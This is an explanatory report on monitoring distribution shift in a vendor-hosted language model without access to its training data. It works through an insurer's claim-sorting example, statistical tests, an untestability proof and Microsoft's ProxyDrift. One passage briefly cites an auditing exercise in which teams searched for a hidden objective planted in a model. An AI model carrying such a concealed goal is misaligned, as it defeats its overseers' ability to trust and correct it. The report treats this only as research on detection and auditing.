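# Detecting distribution shift when the deployer cannot see the model's training data

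## What a deployer can and cannot see

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. A model that sorted emails well in the year it was trained may sort them badly three years later, because people write about different things or use different words for the same things. The software gives no error message when this happens and keeps returning answers in the usual format, so someone has to notice that more of them are wrong.

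Detecting distribution shift used to be the job of whoever had trained the model and still had the training data. Many organisations now build on a model that another company trained. In this report, the deployer is the organisation that builds the product, and the vendor is the company that trained and supplied the model. The training distribution, P, describes how likely each possible input was to appear in the data the model learned from. The deployment distribution, Q, describes how likely each input is to reach the deployer's system now. A deployer constantly sees examples from Q but usually has none from P.

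Suppose an insurer receives 2,000 claim messages a week and sends each one to a language model hosted on the vendor's computers. It instructs the model to answer with one of six categories: collision, theft, fire, water damage, hail or liability. The answer determines which team reads the message first. The insurer keeps every message and answer, and its claims handlers correct some of the mistakes days or weeks later.

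Three events will cause problems. A hailstorm raises hail claims from 2% of messages to 10%, or from 40 a week to 200. Claims for e-scooter battery fires, which the insurer has never received before, begin to make up 1% of messages, or 20 a week. At some point, the vendor also updates the model, while the messages stay the same.

### Why the training distribution matters

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to lower its average error over the training examples. A kind of input that makes up a tenth of those examples therefore affects the parameters much more than one that makes up a thousandth, and a kind that never occurs has no effect. How the model handles an input of a kind absent from training depends on how well patterns learned from other inputs apply to it. According to Google Cloud's *Model monitoring overview*, a model performs best on data similar to its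 training data, and its performance can fall as the data move away from that, even though the model itself has not changed.

It is harder to say how much distribution shift degrades language models' performance. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned three small open models (7 to 14 billion parameters) on real prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models, using prompts from one period, group of users or region. They tested each model on prompts from a different period, group or region and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on prompts from the same source as the test. GPT-4o judged which answers were better. Across 192 such settings, the mismatched model lost 73% of the comparisons on average.

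The 73% figure is the share of comparisons the mismatched model lost, not a fall in accuracy, and the results behind it vary widely. The mismatched model lost about 88% of comparisons across regions and groups of users, while across time it lost 44% and won 37%. By the researchers' main similarity measure, the user groups were slightly closer together than the time periods, yet the loss rate between groups was twice as high. Part of that gap may come from the design, since both models in the time comparisons shared much of their training data. A large hosted model trained on a far wider mix of data presumably loses less often, but the experiment did not include one.

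### Kinds of shift

Write X for an input and Y for its correct answer. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

P(Y | X) is the probability of an answer given an input. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* (the documentation of a software library for checking data) distinguishes the standard kinds of shift by which factor changes.

In **covariate shift**, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. For example, after the insurer launches a phone app, customers who used to write three paragraphs now dictate two lines, but a burst pipe still counts as water damage.

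In **label shift**, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. The hailstorm is an example if hail claims still read as they did before. The mix of messages changes with the mix of categories, so a monitor that looks only at messages has a change to detect. A model tuned to the old proportions may assign too few messages to the category that has become common.

In **concept drift**, P(Y | X) changes. Suppose the insurer changes its rules so that rain coming in through a hail-broken window counts as hail damage instead of water damage. Some of the same messages now have different correct answers. If P(X) stays exactly the same, no analysis of the messages alone can reveal the change; *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) calls such a shift unidentifiable without labels. To detect it, the insurer would need its handlers' corrections or a colleague who knows about the new rule.

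**Semantic novelty** means inputs of a new kind or meaning, such as the scooter fires, rather than familiar content in a new form, such as the dictated messages. Formally, it is a change in P(X) into a region where the model had few or no training examples. It needs its own name because the existing categories may not include a correct one for these inputs. For example, nobody at the insurer has decided whether a rented scooter burning out a hallway is a fire claim or a liability claim.

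Real events mix these kinds. A hailstorm may also bring in first-time claimants who write differently. The vendor's update is a model change rather than a distribution shift, because it changes how the model answers messages but not the messages themselves or their correct answers.

### Four levels of access

The statistics a monitor can compute depend on what the vendor provides. At the lowest level of access, the deployer gets **text output only**, which *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) describes as the situation at many commercial services. The insurer can still count how many messages the model puts in each category every week. It can also run the messages through an encoder of its own choosing, a second model that turns each text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts lie close together. It can ask again with the six categories in a different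 order and record whether the answer changes. But it can't directly tell a firm answer from a near tie, and would have to send the model the same message many times and count the answers.

A deployer can sometimes see **token probabilities**. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Some services return the logarithms of the highest few. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, would return between 5 and 20 of them.

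With those numbers a monitor can measure doubt. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for language models that choose from a list of options, records among other things the highest probability, the margin between the top two options and the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 when one option has all the probability to 1 when all are equally likely. For six categories with probabilities p₁ to p₆ the entropy is

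H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₆ log p₆) / log 6

If the model gives hail 95% and every other category 1%, H is about 0.16. If it gives fire 40%, collision 35% and splits the rest evenly, H is about 0.80. The text output may be a single confident-looking word in both cases. The system also adds up the probabilities of all the permitted answers. A low total means most of the probability lies on text that names no category, which could help detect scooter fires. Neither measure helps when the model gives nearly all the probability to a wrong category.

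A deployer also cannot count on getting token probabilities. In January 2026 a developer reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, that a request for them returned an empty list as soon as the answer had to follow a fixed format. The developer wanted them as a confidence signal for classification labels, which is very nearly the insurer's use. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message indicating that they are unavailable for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering.

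**Downloadable weights** (the model's parameters, which the deployer runs on its own machines) let the deployer inspect the model's internal values. *SHIFT-JEV* averages the values that the final layer produces over the tokens of an input, and measures how far this average lies from its nearest neighbours in a stored pool of ordinary inputs. The monitor therefore compares inputs using the model's own representation, whereas an outside encoder can only measure similarity in its own. D3M, the method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), also needs no training data once it is monitoring, but it needs the model to process each batch of inputs and samples outputs from the last layer. Another advantage is that weights on the deployer's own disk change only when the deployer changes them.

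A monitor needs **weights and open training data** to draw examples from P and compare them directly with current inputs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing exercise in which several teams had to find a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. The exercise shows how much such access can matter, although looking for a planted objective is a different task from looking for shift. The insurer has text output and, with luck, token probabilities.

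### Testing for a difference

With any monitor, the deployer needs a way to tell whether this week's numbers differ from earlier ones by more than chance. The usual tool is a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. One sample is the reference sample, the examples with which the deployer compares current inputs. The other is a window, a batch of consecutive inputs tested together. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) frames shift detection this way. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from one distribution, and the test measures how surprising the data would be if that were true.

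One version needs no theory beyond shuffling. Let the reference sample be an ordinary week, in which the model labels 40 messages as hail, and the window the week of the storm, in which it labels 200. The difference is 160. Now pool all 4,000 messages, shuffle them, deal them into two piles of 2,000 and count again. Do this a thousand times. The piles typically end up a dozen or so hail messages apart, and 30 or more apart only about one time in twenty. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one, and here it is practically zero, since a gap of 160 essentially never comes up. (It is not the probability that nothing has changed, although people often read it so.)

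The deployer raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a threshold, often 0.05. That threshold sets the false alarm rate, which is how often the monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed. At 0.05, a weekly test gives two or three false alarms a year, and more if the insurer tests all six categories separately. *SHIFT-JEV* uses a stricter standard. It simulates whole streams of decisions without any shift and chooses the alarm levels so that at most 5% of those streams ever trigger an alarm.

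A test's power is the chance that it raises an alarm when something has changed. It is close to 100% for the hailstorm but very low for the scooter fires. Suppose the insurer gets about 200 fire claims in a normal week, and the model labels every scooter fire as fire. If scooter fires raise the count to 220, the increase is well within the normal variation between two weeks, and a test at the 0.05 significance level would detect it less than 20% of the time. Comparing ten weeks of messages on each side would raise the power to about 90%, but the insurer would have to wait ten weeks to collect the new messages.

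But according to DataEval, a test on a very large window will flag differences too small to affect the model's performance. One of the library's detectors counts at most 75 examples, however many it receives, so that only a shift of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation or more will trigger it.

### One message or a whole week

A two-sample test checks whether a window of messages as a whole differs from the reference sample. It cannot identify which messages are unusual, and Rabanser and colleagues state that their approach cannot decide whether any given example belongs to the old distribution. Other methods score inputs one at a time, such as by the distance from a message's embedding to the nearest embeddings in the reference sample.

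The insurer's events show why the choice matters. The hail claims are unusual only in number, so scoring messages individually gives no reason to flag any of the 200. A scooter fire may well look strange by itself, but a test on 2,000 messages would miss twenty of them. Scoring also produces false alarms. If the insurer sets the threshold so that 95% of ordinary messages score below it, someone has to read about 99 ordinary messages every week, along with any scooter fires the score picks out.

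### The usual advice

Both approaches need a reference sample, and the standard guidance is to use the training data. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* recommends training data as the more meaningful baseline for changes in inputs. AWS's *Create a Baseline*, which documents a monitoring tool that Amazon has since closed to new customers, calls the training set "usually a good baseline dataset". This guidance is for customers who have trained a model themselves, mostly on tables of numbers and categories, and can point the tool at the training file. The insurer can't do this because its vendor keeps the training data private for commercial and legal reasons.

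Evidently AI, a company that makes monitoring software, generally advises against using training data as the baseline even when they are available, because developers process the data before use and the selection may be biased. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* suggests that customers without the original data compare current inputs with past ones from the same system. The insurer can do that from its second week onwards. But if its messages were already unlike anything in the training data on the first day and have not changed since, the comparison will find no difference.

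## What counts as shift when the training data are hidden

People who monitor models can mean three different things when they ask whether the data has drifted. Google Cloud names two of them separately, using "training-serving skew" when current inputs differ from the training data and "inference drift" when they differ from earlier inputs. Elsewhere "drift" can mean either. *FMMO* (2026), a monitoring framework, defines data drift as a shift between past training data and future data. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, define it as a difference between samples from the same setting at different times. The third meaning is a gradual loss of accuracy, which Kanneganti, Mistry and colleagues (2026) call "performance drift" in *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service*.

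For the insurer, the three questions are:

- Do its messages differ from the vendor's training data? This is shift from training, Q ≠ P.
- Do its messages differ from the reference sample it chose, such as its first month of messages? This is shift from baseline, Q ≠ B, where B is the distribution that the reference sample came from.
- Has the model become worse at sorting claims, by more than the insurer will tolerate? Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, write this as M₀ − M₁ > τ, where M₀ is the earlier performance, M₁ the current performance and τ the tolerance.

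Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. To see this, suppose for now that the vendor trained a specialist model only on claim messages, so that Q could in principle equal P.

Shift from training can occur even if the incoming data have not changed over time and the model performs adequately. For example, the vendor may have trained the model on typed letters, while the insurer's customers have always dictated their messages into their phones.

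Data can shift from the baseline without shifting from the training data. Suppose the insurer collects its reference sample in the month of the hailstorm, when 10% of messages concern hail. When the weather clears, the share falls to 2%, and the messages now match the vendor's training data in every respect. The monitor raises an alarm, although the model is working as well as ever.

The model's performance can fall even when the messages still match both the training data and the baseline. For example, if the insurer changes its rule about rain that comes in through hail-broken windows, some of the model's answers will now be wrong.

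Similar mismatches occur in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry practice, notes that methods which compare past with current data may detect shifts that do not affect performance. Kore and colleagues found such a case in 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital group. Their test detected the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay, while the model's average ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones barely moved. (An average can hide a good deal. When they simulated other shifts, scores for individual diseases moved more than the overall scores did.)

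Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed shifts that would not affect a model's outputs. The last layer of an X-ray classifier turns 1,024 internal numbers into a few outputs, and the researchers changed those numbers only in ways that cancel out in that layer. A monitor tracking the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while one tracking the outputs raised none, since the outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places.

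*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* reports that models got worse with age in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, and that changes in the data alone could not explain the decline.

The questions are easy to merge again by accident. Kanneganti and colleagues call a change in inputs "pseudo drift" if the service still maps inputs to answers in the same way, and treat such a change as harmless in the long run. But a model that nobody has updated always keeps the same mapping, even for inputs it gets wrong. If the insurer starts to receive more messages of a kind the model misreads, the model's accuracy falls even though its mapping hasn't changed.

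### A monitor that knows nothing of P

A deployer that sees only its own inputs cannot test for shift from training at all. The proof is short.

Suppose a monitor receives n messages, x₁ to xₙ, drawn from Q. It may also use random numbers U, for example to shuffle the messages. It applies a rule φ, which gives 1 for an alarm and 0 for no alarm. The monitor has no information about P if neither the rule nor anything it uses depends on P.

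1. The probability of an alarm is a(Q) = Pr(φ(x₁, …, xₙ, U) = 1). Once someone has fixed the rule, this number depends on Q and on nothing else.
2. Imagine that the vendor's training distribution was exactly Q. There is no shift from training, so every alarm is false, and the false alarm rate is a(Q).
3. Now imagine that the vendor trained on something quite different, while the insurer receives the same messages as before. Every alarm is now correct, so the probability of an alarm is the monitor's power. But the messages still come from Q and the rule is the same, so this probability is still a(Q).
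4. The power therefore equals the false alarm rate.

If the insurer wants false alarms in at most 5% of weeks whatever its messages look like, the monitor will detect a real shift from training in at most 5% of weeks, which is no better than raising alarms at random at that rate. This limit holds for any window size n. Adding a reference sample of the insurer's own past messages doesn't help, because the probability of an alarm then depends on the distributions of current messages (Q) and past messages (B), but not on the training distribution (P).

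A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a tenth of the messages are in Portuguese relies on a guess about P that the insurer cannot check by looking at its messages. If the vendor trained only on English, the monitor detects the shift every time, but if a tenth of the vendor's data was also in Portuguese, it can give a false alarm every week.

Statisticians call a problem of this kind untestable. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) use the word when no test can have more power, against any alternative, than its guaranteed limit on false alarms. They proved this of a much less obvious problem, testing whether two quantities are independent once a third, continuous quantity is known.

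A more general result shows how much information a test needs. For any two distributions of the data, one without shift and one with it,

power − false alarm rate ≤ d

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In the insurer's case the messages have the same distribution whether or not there is shift from training, so d = 0. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, extend this to whole sets of distributions. They prove that a test with more power than false alarms exists exactly when the two sets, enlarged to include mixtures and certain limits, lie some distance apart.

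Shift can be made testable by ruling out some of the "no shift" possibilities beforehand, as Shah and Peters point out for untestable problems in general. To do this, the insurer has to learn something about P.

### What the deployer does know

In practice a deployer is rarely as ignorant as the proof assumes. To begin with, it has the model, and the training data shaped the model's parameters. Step 3 of the proof fails for a monitor that uses the model's answers, because different training data would have produced a different model, which might answer the same messages differently. (The same dependence lets people infer something about training data from a model's outputs.)

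The insurer also needs to know what is normal. Suppose the model gives its chosen category an average probability of 81%. This could be a sign of unfamiliar messages, or the average could have been 81% on the training data too. D3M, the method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, sets a baseline before deployment by running the model on held-out examples from the training distribution, P, and recording how often variants of its last layer disagree with its answers. After deployment, the monitor raises an alarm if disagreement is unusually high compared with this baseline. D3M therefore needs examples from P to set its threshold, though it needs no training data while it runs. A vendor could do this calibration and publish the threshold, but the insurer can't do it alone. And if two different training sets would have led to identical answers on the insurer's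 messages, a monitor based only on those answers can't identify which one the vendor used.

The vendor may also describe P. One Google Cloud tool saves summary statistics while it trains a model, so that customers can later check for skew without the original data. Even one fact can be enough for a test. Suppose the vendor of the specialist model states that at most 1% of its training messages were in Portuguese. The insurer sets an alarm for any week with 30 or more Portuguese messages out of 2,000. If its messages followed the training distribution, it would get a false alarm in at most about 2% of weeks. If 3% of its messages are in Portuguese, it will get an alarm almost every week. The monitor now has power against a shift in the share of Portuguese, but not against other shifts, such as a change from typed letters to dictation.

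A description that only names the source of the training data is less useful than it appears. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) describes a monitor that compares new recordings with the training recordings. Even when both came from the same benchmark, the monitor treated the new recordings as unfamiliar, partly because the benchmark's training and evaluation parts share no speakers or speech synthesisers. Many deployers lack even a description of the source. Rao and colleagues list poor visibility into data use among the gaps in current monitoring.

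Finally, the claims handlers can supply correct answers, which let the insurer test for a loss of performance without knowing P. Suppose the model sorted 94% of messages correctly in the first month and sorts 88% correctly now, and the insurer tolerates a fall of 3 percentage points. If the handlers checked 200 randomly chosen messages each time, the p-value for a fall of more than 3 points is about 0.15, which is weak evidence. With 1,000 messages each time, it is about 0.01. The corrections that handlers already make can't replace a random sample, because they include only the mistakes that someone noticed. Dolin and colleagues, writing about medical models, add that correct answers often come late, cost a lot or never arrive.

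A deployer cannot tell from accuracy alone why it fell, since unfamiliar messages, a new rule or a vendor update could each have lowered it to 88%. Steady accuracy also doesn't show that the deployment data (Q) resemble the training data (P), because the model may handle unfamiliar messages well.

Even a deployer who had the training data would face some limits. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied detectors that learn from examples of the training distribution and then decide whether each new input belongs to it. They proved that no such detector works in all circumstances. One obstacle is overlap, since no rule can reliably sort a message that could have come from either a familiar or an unfamiliar source. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves a related impossibility result. Both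 results concern decisions about single inputs, so a deployer with samples from both P and Q could still use an ordinary two-sample test to compare whole windows.

### A baseline that was wrong from the start

A comparison with past inputs can fail badly. Suppose that 30% of the insurer's messages, or 600 a week, come from repair garages, which write in trade shorthand such as "OSF wing + bmpr, ADAS recal". The vendor's training data contained almost nothing like it. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of the field, a language model's performance can drop abruptly on highly specialised jargon. Say the model sorts 70% of the garage messages correctly and 95% of the others. It then makes 180 mistakes a week on garage messages and 70 on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 87.5%.

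The insurer uses its first month as the reference sample. Garage shorthand makes up 30% of that sample and 30% of every later month, so a weekly two-sample test at the 0.05 level gives only false alarms, about five over two years. In the same period, the model sends about 26,000 messages to the wrong team.

A more sensitive test would not help, because there is no change to detect. A test for a loss of performance fails for the same reason, since accuracy has stayed at the first month's 87.5%. If the insurer eventually persuades the garages to write in full sentences, the monitor will correctly raise an alarm for the first time, even though the model will be making mistakes less often.

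To find the problem, the insurer has to measure how well the model performs rather than how much anything has changed. If handlers check 200 random messages in the first week, they will find about 25 mistakes, about 18 of them in messages from garages. This check takes little effort, but people skip it. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on asked, "Were performance baselines established?"

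### What "in distribution" means for a general-purpose model

The insurer's real model is a general-purpose one that its vendor trained on trillions of tokens from many kinds of sources, not just claim messages. Strictly speaking, then, Q never equals P. Even if the insurer had the training data, a two-sample test would find a huge difference in the first week, and the insurer would learn nothing useful from it.

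A better question is whether the training data included enough text like the insurer's messages. *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing language models, gives the standard definition: for some threshold λ, an input x is in distribution if P(x) ≥ λ and out of distribution if P(x) < λ. The proof covers this version too, because whether P(x) reaches a threshold is still a fact about P. The definition doesn't specify where to put λ or how similar a text has to be to count as "like" a given message. Similarity matters because almost no full message will have appeared in the training data word for word.

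Some researchers think the idea of an out-of-distribution input no longer works for models trained at this scale. Older experiments created such inputs by choosing a category missing from the training set, such as a picture of a horse for a model trained only on cats and dogs. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, argues that this method fails for these models because they have no fixed list of categories, and calls the boundary "ill-defined". *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) similarly notes that it is hard to say what such large training sets leave out. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) creates a clear case by training a small model from scratch on stories written by GPT-4, which contain almost no typing errors, and then adding typing errors to the test stories. A deployer cannot do this with a hosted model because they do not control its training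 data.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, includes the goal, the form of the interaction and the scoring rule, as well as the text, in the distribution on which people evaluate a language model. A message about rain coming through a broken window is ordinary English, and the training data surely contained thousands like it, but the insurer's rule for classifying it may never have appeared in any public document. A monitor that compared only texts would then treat the message as in distribution and miss that the task is new. On this view, the insurer should stop asking about P and measure how well the model sorts claims.

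The notion is still useful for rare domains. If the model fails on garage shorthand because its training data contained so little of it, the insurer can expect trouble with other trade jargon that nobody has checked yet. The diagnosis also helps the insurer choose a remedy. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, list several ways to adapt a model to a new domain, including retrieval, which means looking up relevant documents and adding them to the prompt. A glossary of garage abbreviations might help the insurer's model a lot, but it would help little if the mistakes came from vague category definitions.

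A text's date can also show that it was not in the training data. Training data that end in January cannot contain a report of a battery recall announced in March. Vendors often publish the cutoff date, and *LUNA* describes how researchers have used later texts as out-of-distribution examples. But a new event does not always produce a new kind of input. Insurance claims from a hailstorm after the cutoff read much like claims from earlier hailstorms. Test sets made of post-cutoff texts also go out of date when the vendor releases a model with a later cutoff.

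Measured competence seems the better guide to whether the insurer should rely on the model, because it concerns the insurer's own task and requires no knowledge of P. The idea of a distribution is still necessary, because 94% accuracy on last spring's messages is good evidence only about similar messages, and last spring's included no scooter fires. The insurer still has to notice when its messages stop resembling the ones on which it checked the model, but it has those on file, unlike the vendor's training data.

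## Finding something else to compare with

The most useful substitute for the training data is the random sample of messages that the insurer's handlers used to check the model during the acceptance period, its first month. Comparing current messages with that sample shows whether the 94% accuracy measured then is still good evidence of the model's current accuracy.

But that sample contains only what arrived in one month, and early users of a service often differ from later ones. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant from January to September 2025. Programming was much more common in January than in September, probably in part because mainstream users had joined a user base that included many developers. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that trends among Bing Copilot users reflected differences between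 people who had started at different times, not changes in anyone's habits. If the insurer tests the model on the first customers to install its app, it should expect an alarm when everyone else arrives, and the alarm would be justified because nobody has checked the model on the newcomers' messages.

A deployer that wants to learn about the training data might use public text as a stand-in, because vendors train on a great deal of it. For example, the insurer could compare its messages with a public collection of consumer complaints. But claim messages differ from consumer complaints, so a two-sample test would raise an alarm in the first week whatever the vendor had trained on. A more similar collection wouldn't solve the problem, because the insurer cannot check whether the vendor used it or what else the vendor added. Public text is more useful for deciding which messages to check first.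 If garage messages differ from it much more than customers' messages do, handlers should start with the garage messages.

The result also depends on when people wrote the public text. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analyses WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and reports that one topic grew from 34% of conversations in January 2025 to 60% in June. A reference sample from January would therefore differ sharply from one from June.

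The insurer could also ask the model to write 1,000 typical claim messages and use those as the reference sample. This sample shows what the model writes when asked for claims. The messages must reflect the training text to some extent, because the model learned by predicting that text, but they also depend on how the request is worded and on the vendor's later training in how to answer people.

Generated text also tends to be too tidy. In *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 100 real user queries and 100 generated ones and asked it to tell them apart. It was right 54% of the time, which is consistent with guessing, but it labeled nearly every query human, including 84% of the generated ones. When it was given a list of telltale signs, such as polished grammar, its accuracy rose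 to 65%. Typing errors, switches between languages and context left unstated distinguished the real queries. A two-sample test on thousands of messages would presumably detect such differences easily and raise an alarm every week.

The last substitute is the deployer's evaluation set, the examples with agreed answers used to test prompts and new model versions. Comparing it with current inputs shows whether scores on the set are a fair guide to performance in use. But people usually choose these examples for coverage. If the insurer's set has 100 messages in each of the six categories, hail makes up 17% of the set but 2% of real messages, so a two-sample test will raise an alarm from the first day. The insurer can partly correct for this by weighting the accuracy in each category by that category's share of real messages, as long as the set's messages in each category resemble the real ones.

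### ProxyDrift

Levit and colleagues work at Microsoft, where privacy rules prevent developers from reading most user requests to the company's AI products. Their system, ProxyDrift, measures how far an evaluation set differs from real use without anyone reading the requests. Inside the protected production environment, it labels each interaction on 21 dimensions, each with a fixed list of labels. For example, there are 25 labels for what the user wants done, 21 for the subject and four for formality. A language model chooses the labels for all but four dimensions, such as length and language, which are measured directly. Only the labels leave the environment, and a scheduled job turns them into daily frequencies.

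For each dimension, ProxyDrift compares the production shares P = (p₁, …, pₙ) with the evaluation shares O = (o₁, …, oₙ). (P here is Microsoft's symbol for production and has nothing to do with the training distribution.) The measure is the Jensen-Shannon distance:

JSD(P, O) = √[ (½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(O‖M)) / ln 2 ]

M is the average of the two sets of shares, and D(P‖M) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) measures how far P is from M. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no label in common.

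If a dimension has three labels, with production shares P = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and evaluation shares O = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), their average is M = (0.55, 0.25, 0.20). D(P‖M) is then about 0.0376 and D(O‖M) about 0.0294. Half their sum is 0.0335. Dividing by ln 2 gives 0.0483, and the square root of that is 0.220.

It is hard to say whether 0.220 is large, so the system compares it with what chance would give. It shuffles the evaluation shares among the labels, measures the distance again and averages over 50,000 shuffles. With three labels there are only six orderings:

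| Evaluation shares | Distance from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.125 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 (the real order) | 0.220 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.259 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.363 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.386 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.425 |

The mean is 0.296, so the alignment score is 1 − 0.220 / 0.296 = 0.26. A perfect match scores 1, and the system replaces negative scores with 0. Levit and colleagues call any score below one third "bad".

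If the evaluation set is balanced, the score can be 0 even when the production shares nearly match it. Suppose each of three labels has exactly a third of the evaluation examples. Shuffling then changes nothing, so the real distance equals the shuffled average and the score is 0, even if the production shares are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The score also has no false alarm rate, because it doesn't depend on how many interactions the shares were calculated from.

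The overall score is a weighted average across dimensions. Experts set the weights, and the system lowers the weight of any dimension that largely repeats another. For example, if the length in words supplies 90% of the information in the length in characters, the system cuts the weight of the length in characters to 28% of its original value.

ProxyDrift runs in a suite of office software with hundreds of millions of users and produces new synthetic evaluation data every week. The main published results concern a feature that creates Excel files. Microsoft's existing test set, assembled by hand to cover the product's functions, scored 0.284 when compared with a week of production data from April 2026. A synthetic set of about 1,000 examples, with each label drawn independently according to its production frequency, scored 0.897, and one that also preserved links between dimensions scored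 0.917.

The synthetic sets were almost certain to score well because they were drawn from the same frequencies that the score compares them with. The quality ratings are more informative. A language model rated the Excel files from 1 to 5, and the average accuracy rating fell from 4.29 on the old set to 3.71 on the synthetic one. Levit and colleagues conclude that the old set had inflated the product's scores. That seems plausible, although generated requests could also be harder than real ones for reasons that the labels don't capture. None of the published evaluations tests whether the score detects a change in production from one month to the next.

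A fixed list of labels cannot show a change within a label. Apart from "unknown", ProxyDrift's language dimension has ten labels, including English, Hindi and "other". Polish and Arabic both fall under "other", so its share would stay the same if Arabic speakers replaced an equal number of Polish speakers. If the insurer's list had only its six categories, messages about scooter fires would be labelled "fire", and 20 extra messages would not stand out from the weekly variation in that category. Adding a label for scooter batteries would help, but someone would have to anticipate the need for it.

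The score is also largely insensitive to how labels combine. The synthetic set that broke every link between dimensions scored only 0.02 lower than the one that kept them, even though it contained implausible mixtures, such as legal documents in a casual tone. The labels also depend on the language model that assigns them. When the team generated new queries from labels and labelled those again, rarer emotions such as curiosity were often relabelled as neutral. If Microsoft replaced the labelling model, the frequencies could change even if users kept making the same requests.

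### Comparing the stream with its own past

A deployer can also compare recent messages with earlier ones from the same stream, which requires no separate reference sample. *STUDD* (2021) distinguishes a fixed reference window, such as the first month, from a sliding one, which moves forward with the stream. With a sliding window, the deployer doesn't have to choose a new baseline after every lasting change, but slow drift becomes part of the baseline and is harder to detect.

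Suppose the share of dictated messages rises by half a percentage point a week, from 10% to 36% in a year. Each week has about 10 more dictated messages than the week before, but chance alone typically makes two weeks differ by around 25. A test at the 5% level that compares each week with the previous one raises an alarm in about 7% of weeks, barely more than the 5% expected if nothing were changing. If the test instead uses the first week as a fixed reference, after eight weeks it compares 280 dictated messages with 200 and detects the change more than 95% of the time. A sliding reference also works if it lags far enough behind. Each week has about 130 more dictated messages than the week three months earlier, a difference the test would almost never miss.

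The right window size depends on how fast the change is, which the deployer doesn't know beforehand. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), large windows may miss rapid changes and small ones may miss gradual changes. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that the drift a detector reports is partly a product of the windows. In their example, the mean of a quantity climbs gradually from 0 to 10. If the detector splits that period in half, the averages of the two halves differ by only about 5, and neither matches the mean at the start or the end.

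They also call drift detection ill-posed, because people usually can't verify whether an alarm in a real stream was correct. On 11 datasets, ordinary models that ignored drift often did better than models that reset themselves after each alarm. This is a good argument against automatic resets. It applies less to the insurer, which can't retrain the vendor's model and would respond to an alarm by having someone read a sample of messages.

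Seasons cause a different problem. In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) call the return of an old distribution reoccurring drift. Suppose water damage makes up 15% of the insurer's messages in summer and 25% in winter, when pipes freeze. Each winter week then has about 500 such messages instead of 300, and a monitor whose reference sample comes from July raises an alarm practically every week until spring. If a second, more serious change happens during those months, the alarm won't reveal it because it is already on.

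A longer baseline isn't enough. If the insurer pools a whole year, the average is 20%, or 400 messages a week, which matches neither summer nor winter. Comparing each week with the same week of the previous year works better, but the insurer can't start for a year, and its only previous winter may have been unusually mild. Shorter cycles matter too. In the Copilot data, programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends, so a reference sample from Monday to Friday would make every Saturday look like a shift.

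All these examples count something that the insurer chose in advance. A more general method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Hinder and colleagues give the reason it works: a stream has drift exactly when its data and their arrival times are statistically dependent. If a classifier can guess from a message's text whether it arrived last week or this week, and does so better than chance on messages held back from its training, the stream has changed. D3 is a detector of this kind, as Kanneganti and colleagues explain in their review of earlier methods. (Other methods, such as maximum mean discrepancy, compare the embeddings directly.)

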